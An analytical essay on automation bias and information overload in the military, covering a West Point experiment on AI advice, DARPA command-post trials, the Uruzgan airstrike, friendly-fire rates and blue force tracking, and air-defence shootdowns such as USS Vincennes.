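### West Point cadets and advice from an AI

The aids in these studies reported a signal or a position. Newer software gives an assessment, such as "this aircraft is hostile", and the user may not know how the software reached it. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested responses to such advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. In China and Russia, they surveyed only city residents. They found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject tend to overrate their understanding of it. People with more experience of AI were better at judging how much to trust it.

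For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking three features: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In the five harder rounds, the picture hid one feature completely, so no one could be sure of the answer.

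After giving a first answer, the person received a second opinion in all but a few rounds, from either an AI or a human analyst. A note described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the person could then keep the first answer or change it.

For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could have checked the aircraft against the guide.

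| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's estimate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. But the figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled either group, because the 516 and 1,592 rounds include those in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in half the rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 rounds, or 7.8 per cent, and the civilians in 143 of 796, or 18.0 per cent. A statistical model that uses only the wrong-advice rounds therefore gives figures about twice as large as the original ones. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice score,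 trust in AI and background in AI. Its range of uncertainty is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong advice changed a cadet's answer about one time in twelve, which is the more useful figure for someone planning to give officers such an aid.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the other main result, that both groups rejected right advice about 45 per cent of the time. If the AI was right in half the rounds, the cadets rejected right advice in 229 of 258 rounds (89 per cent) and the civilians in 718 of 796 (90 per cent). These rates seem implausibly high, probably because the scoring counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer to match it. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having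 rejected the advice.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that people in both groups were more inclined to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice, but the figures do not support this. A fair test would count only the rounds in which the AI was right and the person had first given a different answer.

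### Whether training explains the cadets' result

Kahn and colleagues suggest, but say they cannot prove, that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets harder to mislead. Their best evidence is the cadets' reaction to the note about testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The civilians changed their answers almost equally often whatever the note said, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high for both groups without explaining why, so the pattern is safer to rely on than the exact levels.

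A commander would want a staff officer to pay attention to an adviser's record. The cadets' opinions are also consistent with this. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about the benefits of AI and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

But the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than chance. A person who is guessing loses nothing by following a well-tested adviser, so part of the civilians' apparent automation bias may have been good sense. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they could see that it was wrong. If so, teaching people to recognise aircraft would do more to reduce overreliance than teaching them about AI.

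Two facts count against that account. First, the groups still differed after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Second, only people whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. The cadets were more accurate, so they probably had more chances to be misled, yet they switched to wrong answers less often.

The groups differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had introduced many millions of people to an AI that is fluent and sometimes wrong. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task did not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person still knew little about AI. This is a reasonable reply about the task but a weaker one about trust, which the experiment set out to measure, and they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with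 AI came from the later date. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 57 per cent of them were women, against 28 per cent of the cadets. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. West Point also chooses whom it admits, so the cadets may have been careful with advice before they arrived. Testing new cadets and final-year cadets in the same month would help separate the effects of selection and training.

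### From one person at a screen to a headquarters

A cadet working alone with a picture of an aircraft is in a very different situation from a battle staff. Cadets have not yet served as officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for tests on sergeants, mid-career officers and teams. They also note that standing procedures could require staff to trust an AI more than is warranted. An officer who followed such a procedure would make the same error as a biased officer without being biased, and whoever wrote the procedure would need to correct it.

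They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The Aberdeen trial had given soldiers an unreliable aid 23 years before the cadets took part, though with only twelve people. They cite other recent work, including a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military. It used a conjoint design, in which people judge descriptions of systems whose features the researcher varies. That method can show which features make officers say they would trust a system, but not what they do when the system gives them a wrong answer.

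The West Point experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. These errors may be more common in a headquarters, where a watch officer is more likely to see a contact, hear no alarm and return to other work than to receive a message that a friendly column is hostile. The experiments on identification aids come closer to this situation, since players at the Toronto checkpoint shot friends partly because no dot appeared. However, each figure walked into view alone, and the players had nothing else to watch.

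These tests were also too short for anyone's own skill to fade. The Aberdeen soldiers used their aid for a day, and the median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes.

Perhaps the biggest difference between these experiments and real service is how often the aids failed. The AI at West Point was wrong about half the time, and the weaker Aberdeen device missed two friends in five. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer whose tracker has been right for a month has far less reason to be suspicious than a volunteer whose adviser is wrong every other time. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often people follow a good system on the rare occasion when it fails. To measure that directly, an experimenter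 would have to let people work with a reliable aid for weeks, then introduce a single error, with enough participants to draw conclusions from one error each.

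## Information overload in command posts

Information overload occurs when messages arrive faster than the people on duty can read and make sense of them. A battle captain may have to follow a map, a radio, several chat windows and a video feed at once, whereas a laboratory volunteer usually has only one target and one aid to think about. Overload depends on the staff as much as on the number of messages, so a rested crew of four may easily handle twenty reports an hour when the same number might be too many for one tired lieutenant.

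### How a backlog forms

A simple measure of load is

load = (messages per hour × minutes each one needs) ÷ minutes of attention available per hour

A hypothetical officer who needs two minutes to read, plot and pass on each message can handle 30 an hour. If 40 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour, and after three hours a new message waits an hour before the officer reads it.

Delays start well below a load of 100 per cent because messages come in bunches. If messages arrive at random and vary in how long they take to handle, a standard queueing formula gives the long-run average wait as the average handling time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load).

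| Messages per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

When traffic rises from 27 to 29 messages an hour, the wait more than triples. A headquarters that seems to be coping can therefore fall badly behind after a small increase in traffic.

In practice, officers skim reports instead of working through them in order, and a report may scroll off the chat window before anyone opens it. They also concentrate on the fight that seems most urgent and stop looking at the quiet flank. They read whatever is red or flashing first, so what the software highlights largely determines what they consider.

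Overload can lead to overreliance, partly because any time an officer spends confirming a symbol is taken from other messages. An overloaded officer who accepts what the screen shows may be making a reasonable choice under the circumstances, in which case the remedy is to change the workload rather than the officer. AI tools that filter possible targets could reduce the load, but the officer never sees what they filter out.

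### What officers saw and what they understood

Between 2004 and 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a series of simulated battles to find out whether soldiers could cope with a very large flow of information. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) summarises the results, which Kott's 2008 book *Battle of Cognition* covers at length. Soldiers in mock-up vehicles commanded a lightly armoured force that relied on drones and ground sensors to find the enemy at a distance. Military professionals played the enemy. Because software simulated the battlefield, the researchers could compare where the enemy was with what the sensors had detected and what the commander had recognised.

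Information helped to win battles, and the difference between what the two sides could see was a key predictor of the outcome. But commanders correctly assessed the information available to them only about 60 per cent of the time. They often dismissed or misread correct reports, and they thought their picture was more complete than it was. No one fought the same battles with a paper map, so the 60 per cent figure does not show that the displays made understanding worse. An officer with fewer sensors might have had much less information but understood a larger share of it.

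More than half of all decisions were about getting more information. Managing the sensors became the main work of many commanders, who delegated other tasks. Even so, they lost track of which areas the sensors had covered and when, and often did not notice the gaps, which made an ambush more likely.

Overload is only part of the explanation. Kott and colleagues attribute much of the misunderstanding to "belief persistence", which means keeping an interpretation after evidence contradicts it. A second DARPA programme offers some support for this. Commanders fought wargames against insurgents in a city. In half the games a human staff estimated where the enemy was and what he would do next, and in the other half software did. The software's errors were smaller on average, so the data contained enough for better estimates than the staffs produced. The researchers often saw staffs apply a pattern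 they had learned earlier and discount reports that did not fit it, a habit that more time would not necessarily have cured. But software can also process every report without tiring, so the comparison cannot rule out overload.

Discussion did not reliably improve understanding. In one of the earlier experiments, three of seven discussions improved the commander's understanding, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a mistake. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. In the city wargames, staffs that conferred more understood the enemy less well, though this may be because confused staffs had more to discuss.

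Commanders often assumed that subordinates could see their intent on the shared display, but the subordinates could not. For example, the symbol for a company halted beside a river looks the same whether the company is about to cross or has orders to stay put. *Battle Command Teams' Workload*, which covers an experiment with the Army's planned Future Combat System, also describes teams that failed to develop and improve a shared understanding of the situation. The least experienced level of command agreed most consistently. The experiment could not separate the effects of the tools from those of doctrine, training and organisation.

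### More reports and more channels

A much simpler game tested whether people can use extra information when all of it is relevant. Twenty-four civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory moved four units around a map to capture targets, using text reports of each target's position. Half the reports were right and the rest were off by one square. Players could sometimes work out the exact position by combining reports. For example, a target reported at C7 and again at C9 had to be at C8.

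Players who received one report per target took 19 seconds on average to capture it. With five or nine reports they took 21 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A computer program that combined the reports perfectly got faster when it had more of them. The extra reports therefore contained useful information, but they didn't make the players faster.

In a second version, 28 pairs of students divided the work, with one reading intelligence and the other moving units. Pairs who both saw everything were not faster than pairs who saw only what their own jobs required, and they reported less awareness of the situation and less trust in each other. The students rated their own awareness, so the lower ratings may reflect lower confidence rather than poorer understanding.

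The game also had two intelligence sources, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Pairs took 11 seconds per target when the screen labelled each source's reliability correctly, 13 seconds when it showed no labels and 17 seconds when it swapped the labels. Only the slowdown from swapped labels was statistically clear. Players probably relied on the labels because they had little time to judge the sources by their results, so a misleading reliability score on a busy display is worse than none.

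The number of sources, as well as the amount of information, can affect how hard a system is to work with. In the workstation experiment, battle captains understood the same amount of information about equally well from two sources or six, but found two harder to work with. Worthan had expected six to be harder. The officers spent 40 minutes at each workstation, and their previous experience with digital systems did not predict how well they understood the information or how hard they found the workstations to use.

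One likely reason is that a spoken message is lost unless somebody writes it down, perhaps while the next call is coming in, whereas a chat message or e-mail stays on the screen until the officer is ready for it. If so, taking screens out of a command post and sending the same messages by radio would increase the load, and the way information is arranged may matter more than how much of it there is.

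Twelve officers are too few to establish that understanding was equal, and 40 minutes is much shorter than a night shift. The experiment shows that extra channels need not be harmful in themselves, but it does not test what happens when each channel brings new messages, as it usually does in a real headquarters.

### Slow reports and larger headquarters

In the field, information can be accurate and still arrive too late. In *Cognitive Impact of a C4ISR Tactical Network*, Bowman and Thomas (2009) followed 39 soldiers with networked radios, displays, drones and ground sensors. They formed two reconnaissance platoons and a small company headquarters, and operated against live opponents who followed a script. The opponents' leader, who knew where his own soldiers had been, rated the accuracy of about nine in ten of the platoons' reports as medium or high.

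But a written report took an average of six minutes and 11 seconds to arrive, including at least two minutes before anyone sent it. Scouts radioed what they had seen to a platoon sergeant at the vehicles, who combined the reports and typed a message. The sergeant became the bottleneck, and network delays added to the wait.

On one mission, one platoon warned the other that enemy vehicles had escaped from a village about two miles away. By the time the message arrived, the enemy vehicles were in among the second platoon's vehicles. Messages took about six minutes to arrive on average, and a vehicle can cover two miles in that time at only about 19 mph (31 km/h).

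The equipment also drew soldiers' attention away from their immediate surroundings, according to Bowman and Thomas. One soldier complained that the map had too many friendly icons to make sense of. The platoon whose handheld devices worked better rated its own performance at 74 out of 100, while the other platoon rated itself at 53, but the first platoon's reports were no more accurate. Since no platoon worked without the network, the trial cannot show how much the network helped or hindered them overall.

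The trial included a small test of losing the feed, in which friendly hackers sent the soldiers false reports and blocked some of their devices. The soldiers usually spotted the false reports quickly by checking with each other by voice. They then stopped using the affected device and followed the situation by radio, where reports were slightly slower and less complete. Intermittent blocking was harder to recognise because the network often dropped out by itself.

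More equipment can also slow a headquarters by making it bigger. For *Network Centric Operations and the Brigade Unit of Action*, Minami and Rhodes interviewed Army officers and built a computer model of a battalion command post. In the model, each new system needs people to run it. The extra people make the post larger and add layers of supervision, so information flows less well inside it. When systems were added more often, the flow inside the post became much worse and the flow between headquarters fell slightly. Removing layers of command greatly improved the flow between headquarters.

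These results are a hypothesis to test in trials with real brigades, because they follow largely from what Minami and Rhodes assumed about size and hierarchy. The numbers come from the model, not from measurements. The model scores information flow from zero to ten, but one of its charts has an axis that goes up to 60.

Information overload remains a problem in command posts. The U.S. Army's *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation* calls for the 101st Airborne Division to change how its staff sections handle data on the current-operations floor, as divisions replace brigades as the Army's main units in large-scale combat.

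### The Uruzgan airstrike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. A US special forces team was working with Afghan troops in the village of Khod. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, but the team's commander believed they held insurgents trying to outflank him.

The commander was seven miles away and could not see the vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He depended on the crew of a Predator drone, who tracked the vehicles for three and a half hours from an Air Force base in Nevada. An AC-130 gunship had also been watching, but it left at 5:34 a.m. because it was low on fuel. Shortly before it left, the team's air controller had stressed the need for positive identification before attacking,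 according to the geographer Derek Gregory's *Post-Atomic Eyes*.

Several other groups had the drone's video, including a unit of analysts in Florida. *Kill Chain*, a book extract published by HuffPost, describes one analyst watching the screen while another typed their conclusions. Colleagues known as screeners then passed these by chat to an intelligence coordinator in Nevada. The officer in charge in Florida became concerned enough to double the staff at every position. The special operations headquarters in Kandahar, which supervised the team in Khod, also received the video.

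Evidence against striking the convoy was available. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports the investigation's finding that two children had been seen among the vehicles before the strike. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), he also blamed command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the situation and give the commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat.

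*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reports that, eleven months after the strike, Air Force and Army officials also named information overload as an underlying cause. The drone crew had been watching video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges with analysts and troops. ClearanceJobs' *Data Overload Bogging Down Military* (2011) quotes the military as saying that the deaths were avoidable "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

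Expectation explains the crew's error better than overload does, although the crew was certainly busy and a busy crew can lose a message. Overload alone should cause people to miss signs of an attack as well as signs of civilians, but McHale found an error in one direction. A crew also cannot downplay information that it has not noticed. People who already thought they were watching insurgents had a reason to treat the children as a detail. Overload probably made matters worse by leaving less time to question the first interpretation.

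Overload also does not explain the ground commander's mistake. He had waited several hours before the attack and had too little information. As with the Black Hawks over Iraq, people with screens had evidence that could have prevented the deaths, but it did not reach the person deciding whether to fire.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two of lower rank. He ordered a mobile team to evaluate and train command posts in the field, with intensive work on identifying combatants. Other changes included realistic exercises before deployment and standard terms for use under stress. None of the announced changes specifically limited the number of video feeds or chat exchanges a crew had to follow.

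## Friendly-fire rates and blue force tracking from 1991 to Afghanistan

Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American battle deaths in the 1991 Gulf War and about 11 per cent in the main fighting of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army began putting blue force tracking in its vehicles between the two wars. The percentages are weak evidence that the trackers caused the fall, because both are based on small numbers of deaths and the wars differed in much more than their equipment.

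### The counts

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent. It also injured 72 of the 467 wounded, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Deaths and injuries together come to 107 of 615 casualties, or 17 per cent, so the percentage cited for the war depends on whether the wounded are included.

For 2003, the Air & Space Forces Association gave a preliminary figure of about 11 per cent of 115 deaths, or roughly 13 people, from friendly fire. Larkin (2005), in *Air-to-Ground Fratricide Reduction Technology*, put the share at about 18 per cent. (Fratricide is the military term for friendly fire.) One incident could account for much of the gap. On 23 March 2003, a Marine air controller near Nasiriyah believed that no friendly unit had crossed a canal ahead of him. He cleared two A-10 attack aircraft to fire on the far side,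 where a Marine company was already fighting. Investigators concluded that the enemy had killed eight of the 18 Marines who died, but could not establish whose fire killed the other ten. Larkin's list has nine friendly-fire deaths (8 per cent of 115) without those ten, and 19 (17 per cent) with them.

The later data are thinner. Larkin calculated that friendly fire caused 7 per cent of American combat casualties in Afghanistan up to December 2004, nearly all of them from air attack. In a 2010 analysis summarised by FAS, an American science-policy organisation, Catherine Webb and Kate Hewett of the US Army's aeromedical laboratory counted 55 Army friendly-fire incidents between 11 September 2001 and March 2008, in which 30 soldiers died. The commentary site StrategyPage (2010) put these deaths at about 1 per cent of combat deaths, which implies about 3,000 combat deaths in total.

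| Campaign and measure | Friendly fire | All causes in combat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, US deaths | 35 | 148 | 24% |
| 1991, US killed and wounded | 107 | 615 | 17% |
| 2003 main combat phase, US deaths (preliminary) | about 13 | 115 | 11% |
| Afghanistan to December 2004, US killed and wounded | 34 | about 490 (implied) | 7% |
| September 2001 to March 2008, US Army deaths | 30 | about 3,000 (implied) | 1% |

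Webb and Hewett also found that friendly-fire incidents increased between 2004 and 2007. They wrote that experts blamed the pace of operations and reliance on technology, but called this explanation speculation. Testing it with incident counts would also require counts of the patrols and firefights in which incidents could have happened.

### Why "two percent" was too low

For decades military writers gave 2 per cent as the normal share of casualties from friendly fire, which made the 1991 rate look unprecedented. In *Friendly Fire*, Sa'adah (1992) traced the number to a 1915 survey of French rear hospitals, which found that French guns had caused 2.2 per cent of the artillery wounds treated there. The survey missed everyone who died before reaching a rear hospital, and the figure covered only artillery. General Percin, who published it after the war, thought it far too low but used it because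 all sides in a bitter argument would accept it.

An American infantry textbook repeated Percin's estimate. In 1982 the Army officer Charles Shrader concluded from reported incidents that friendly fire caused rather less than 2 per cent of casualties. He later withdrew the figure, telling a reporter that it "wasn't by any means scientifically derived".

Incident reports cover only the friendly-fire cases that somebody recognised and wrote down. A soldier hit by a shell at night seldom knows who fired it, and his commander may be reluctant to find out. In a casualty survey, researchers start with everyone killed or wounded in a defined fight and try to establish what hit each of them. Sa'adah, an Army doctor, found five earlier studies of this general kind and, where he could, recalculated their results under the Army's newer definition of friendly fire, which excludes accidents such as a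 rifle going off during cleaning.

| Study | Casualties examined | Share from friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 12% |
| Autopsies from Bougainville | 91 deaths | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% |
| Autopsies from Vietnam | 500 deaths | 10% |

The Vietnam figures are probably low. They count only casualties from four weapons that the enemy was very unlikely to have, and leave out grenades and mortars because the published data did not separate American ones from enemy ones. Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* found a friendly-fire rate of 10 to 15 per cent across most of the century's wars.

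By that standard, the 11 per cent rate in 2003 is ordinary, and the 24 per cent rate in 1991 is high but has a precedent at Bougainville. Sa'adah considered even the 1991 figure a minimum, because investigators did not examine every casualty with an open mind about who had fired. But they were unusually well placed to identify American tank fire, because only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which left traces on whatever they hit.

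The 1 per cent figure for 2001 to 2008 comes from incident reports, as does Shrader's. StrategyPage argues that an incident can hardly go unrecorded any more. That is plausible for an air strike but less so for a confused exchange of rifle fire in the dark.

### What a fair rate would count

Even a perfect count would leave a problem with the percentage itself:

share = friendly-fire deaths ÷ (friendly-fire deaths + deaths from enemy fire)

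The share of battle deaths caused by friendly fire depends partly on how many soldiers the enemy kills. Thirteen friendly-fire deaths are 11 per cent of 115 battle deaths but 1.3 per cent of 1,000, so an army could make the same mistakes in two wars and appear nearly nine times as careless in the one where the enemy killed fewer of its soldiers. In 1991, friendly fire killed 35 Americans, while enemy fire and other combat causes killed 113. Had those other causes killed ten times as many, friendly fire would have accounted for 3 per cent of the total.

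Friendly fire's share of deaths is a particularly poor measure of a tracker's value, because knowing the location of friendly units also helps a force fight the enemy. A tracker that halved deaths from both friendly and enemy fire would save many lives but leave the share unchanged.

Some officers preferred to compare friendly-fire deaths with enemy deaths. In 1991 there were 35 against 20,000 or more, well under 1 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this comparison suited a war against an equal opponent, where relative losses help decide who wins. For a war the United States was almost sure to win, it preferred the share of American casualties caused by friendly fire. Sa'adah called measures based on enemy losses "machines for the perpetual generation of dishonest reports" and objected that nobody can count those losses completely.

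A better denominator would be the number of opportunities for a mistake, and one possible measure of that is shots fired. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991), American forces fired more than 1,000 anti-radar missiles, and at least four apparently homed in on American radars or ships, a rate of roughly four in 1,000. But a shot into a night battle is much more likely to hit a friend than a shot across empty desert. Ideally one would count how often a friendly vehicle came into somebody's sights and how often that person fired, but no army records this in war.

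The nearest available measure is time in the field. Syms (2008), in *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts*, divided the number of British incidents, including harmless ones, by the number of days each battalion-sized unit spent in the combat area.

| Campaign | British incidents | Battalion-days | Incidents per battalion-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 20 | 242 | 0.08 |
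| Kuwait, 1991 | 20 | 87 | 0.23 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 46 | 637 | 0.07 |

A sample from Normandy in 1944 gave a rate of about 0.1. Syms, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, concluded that the rate depended more on human factors than on technology. The measure has its own flaw, because it counts a battalion resting behind the line the same as one attacking at night. The fighting in the 1991 ground war took place within about 100 hours, which probably explains much of that war's high rate.

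### Whether tracking reduced friendly fire

Lieutenant General Wallace, whose corps led the Army's advance in 2003, called the tracking system "extraordinarily successful", the Air & Space Forces Association reported. Army officers said it made navigation easier and reduced the risk of hitting their own side. Their testimony deserves some weight because casualty counts don't include the times a gunner saw a blue icon and held fire.

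The pattern of deaths also offers some evidence that the trackers worked. In 1991, fire from the ground killed 24 of the 35 Americans who died from friendly fire, and aircraft killed 11. On Larkin's list for 2003, aircraft killed between six and 16, depending on how many of the deaths at Nasiriyah are counted, and all other friendly fire killed three. Ground vehicles had the trackers, while few aircraft could display their positions, so deaths declined most where the equipment was in use.

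But Larkin warned that the list of ground incidents was probably incomplete. Wounds also fell less sharply than deaths. Friendly fire other than air attack wounded 57 Americans in 1991 and at least 31 in 2003. Most of the 1991 ground deaths occurred during two days of armoured fighting against Iraqi formations, much of it at night. Iraq's army was weaker in 2003 and fought fewer such battles.

The equipment was also scarce. Before the invasion, the Pentagon distributed a little over 1,000 of the Army's satellite-linked sets among American and British ground forces. Just before the war, an officer told Stars and Stripes (2003) that a vehicle network was "not a panacea", because not everyone on the battlefield would have it. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* had recommended that the Pentagon draw up a common design for all its identification equipment. The Pentagon finished the design at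 the end of 2003, months after the invasion.

The British figures are even harder to reconcile with a large effect from tracking. Britain's incident rate fell by about two-thirds between 1991 and 2003, although its forces had very few tracking sets. The 2003 rate was about the same as in the Falklands, before anyone had tracking sets. Syms points out that British troops in 2003 faced a less capable enemy than in 1991 and spent much of the campaign taking over ground from the Americans.

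Nobody compared similar units with and without trackers, and the rarity of incidents would have made that difficult. If tracking halved the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 incidents per battalion-day, a study would need about 470 battalion-days with trackers and 470 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, by a standard formula. The entire British campaign of 2003 came to 637 battalion-days. Tracking probably prevented some deaths, but the casualty figures cannot show how many.

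Exercises give a better idea of what perfect tracking could achieve. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a RAND study of mock battles at the Army's National Training Center in California, where lasers stand in for shells and computers record who hit whom. In half of the 18 friendly-fire cases the study examined, the shooter would have held fire if he had known where a neighbouring unit was. In another third, he needed to know the position of a single stray vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were close together, and he would have needed a device that identified the target itself. Tracking could therefore have helped in up to five-sixths of the cases, if every vehicle had carried a set, every position had been current and every gunner had checked the display.

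### Task Force 1-41, February 1991

One American infantry task force suffered three friendly-fire attacks in eleven days, which together killed eight soldiers and wounded 38. Its commander described the attacks in *Task Force 1-41 Infantry* (Hillman, 1993).

In the first, just after midnight on 17 February, three Apache helicopters came to look for Iraqi vehicles. The task force gave them the map reference of the last sighting. The lead pilot, who commanded the helicopter battalion, found two vehicles and measured their position with a laser. His display now showed the reference he had entered for the enemy and the one he had just measured, about five kilometres apart. He read out the entered reference by mistake, so the ground commanders heard the one they expected and approved the attack. His missiles hit an American Bradley fighting vehicle and a radar carrier.

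The crew had several chances to catch the error. A wingman's instruments placed the targets two kilometres south of the reported enemy position, among the Americans. The lead pilot moved closer to check but broke away when a radar warning went off in his cockpit, and the pilots stopped discussing the discrepancy. The American line also curved back on that side, so from the air the two vehicles appeared to be in front of it. By agreement, the helicopters carried no copy of the task force's map overlay, which would have shown the curve.

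A blue icon on the target might well have stopped him. The vehicles were stationary, so even an old position report would have been accurate. But he already had the correct position in front of him and overlooked it because everything else seemed to fit.

Ten days later the task force attacked Republican Guard positions in darkness, rain and smoke. When one company commander's Bradley broke down, he jumped into another and left his GPS receiver behind. His company drifted to the right. He soon noticed, reported it by radio and arranged to rejoin the unit ahead, but the way back crossed the rest of the brigade's line of advance. He saw American tanks and mistook them for the unit he was meeting. Iraqi rockets then struck around his vehicles, tanks from the neighbouring battalion opened fire on them, and five of his soldiers died.

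Before dawn, tanks from the same neighbouring battalion hit the task force's leading companies from the left, killing one more man and destroying four tanks. A ceasefire call on the brigade radio net ended the shooting.

Trackers would have shown each battalion where the other was, although with delays like those of 2003, the icons would have lagged behind moving vehicles. Hillman wanted better identification equipment but warned the Army against relying too heavily on it, and he called for more training in situations like those his soldiers had faced.

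### A changed battery, December 2001

On 5 December 2001, American special forces in Afghanistan called in a B-52 to attack a Taliban position with a satellite-guided bomb, which flies to whatever coordinates the aircrew enters. The team's air controller had worked out the target's coordinates on a GPS receiver and then changed the receiver's battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position. Larkin reports that the controller, apparently unaware of this default, sent those coordinates to the aircraft. The bomb killed three Americans and at least five of their Afghan allies.

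No equipment had malfunctioned. The receiver gave an accurate position and the bomb went where it was sent, but the coordinates on the screen now referred to a different place, and the display did not indicate the change. The B-52's crew had little way to tell who was at the aim point.

This is one of the clearest cases for checking in the record. Comparing the coordinates with the team's own position would have taken seconds, and an error was likely to kill everyone nearby. With a paper map, the controller could have checked without relying on the receiver. The bomber's crew could also have caught the mistake if the aircraft had displayed friendly positions, and software could have flagged any target at the requester's own position.

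### Strobes that the bomber could not see, June 2014

In June 2014, an American B-1 bomber mistakenly bombed the troops it was supporting in Afghanistan, killing five Americans, according to the Associated Press. The soldiers had infrared strobe lights to mark themselves as friendly, but the aircraft's targeting sensor could not detect them.

Larkin had explained the mismatch nine years earlier. These strobes flash in the near-infrared, just beyond visible light, and night-vision goggles can detect them. Thermal sensors detect much longer wavelengths, so they cannot pick up a working strobe at any distance. Goggles can pick one up from about four kilometres in clear air, but a bomber may be circling further away than that.

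A sensor that cannot detect strobes shows no flash from friendly or enemy troops, so the absence of a flash does not indicate whether troops are friendly. Anyone who believes the sensor can detect strobes will take that absence as strong evidence of an enemy.

The Army had met this problem in 1991. According to Hillman, the marker lights it hurried to the Gulf did not show up in the thermal sights of its own tanks and helicopters. Before their first mission together, his crews and the Apache crews had looked at one another's vehicles through those sights, a check that would reveal an invisible strobe in minutes. The check did not prevent the attack on the two vehicles on 17 February, because the pilot mistook their location.

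## Air-defence crews that shot at the wrong aircraft

An air-defence crew often has only a minute or two to decide whether a contact on its screens is an enemy. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 US Army Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one, and in 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a fighter from its own carrier group. Only the Patriot screens displayed a false identity, so overreliance on automation does not explain all of these shootdowns.

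| Case | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Evidence against that belief | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, airliner | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian code | A fighter descending to attack | The ship's own height readings; a nearby frigate's assessment | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain |
| Patriot, Tornado | A missile homing on the battery's radar | The same | No known Iraqi threat of that kind | About a minute |
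| Patriot, F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | The same | No missile existed | A few minutes at most |
| *Gettysburg*, F/A-18s | Two unknown contacts | Anti-ship cruise missiles | The first jet had checked in to land on the carrier | One to three minutes |

### USS *Vincennes*, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

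Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with the data the ship's AEGIS air-defence system had recorded. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and answering IFF queries with a Mode III code, as an airliner should. It was at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired. But crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, and some remembered it being below 8,000 feet.

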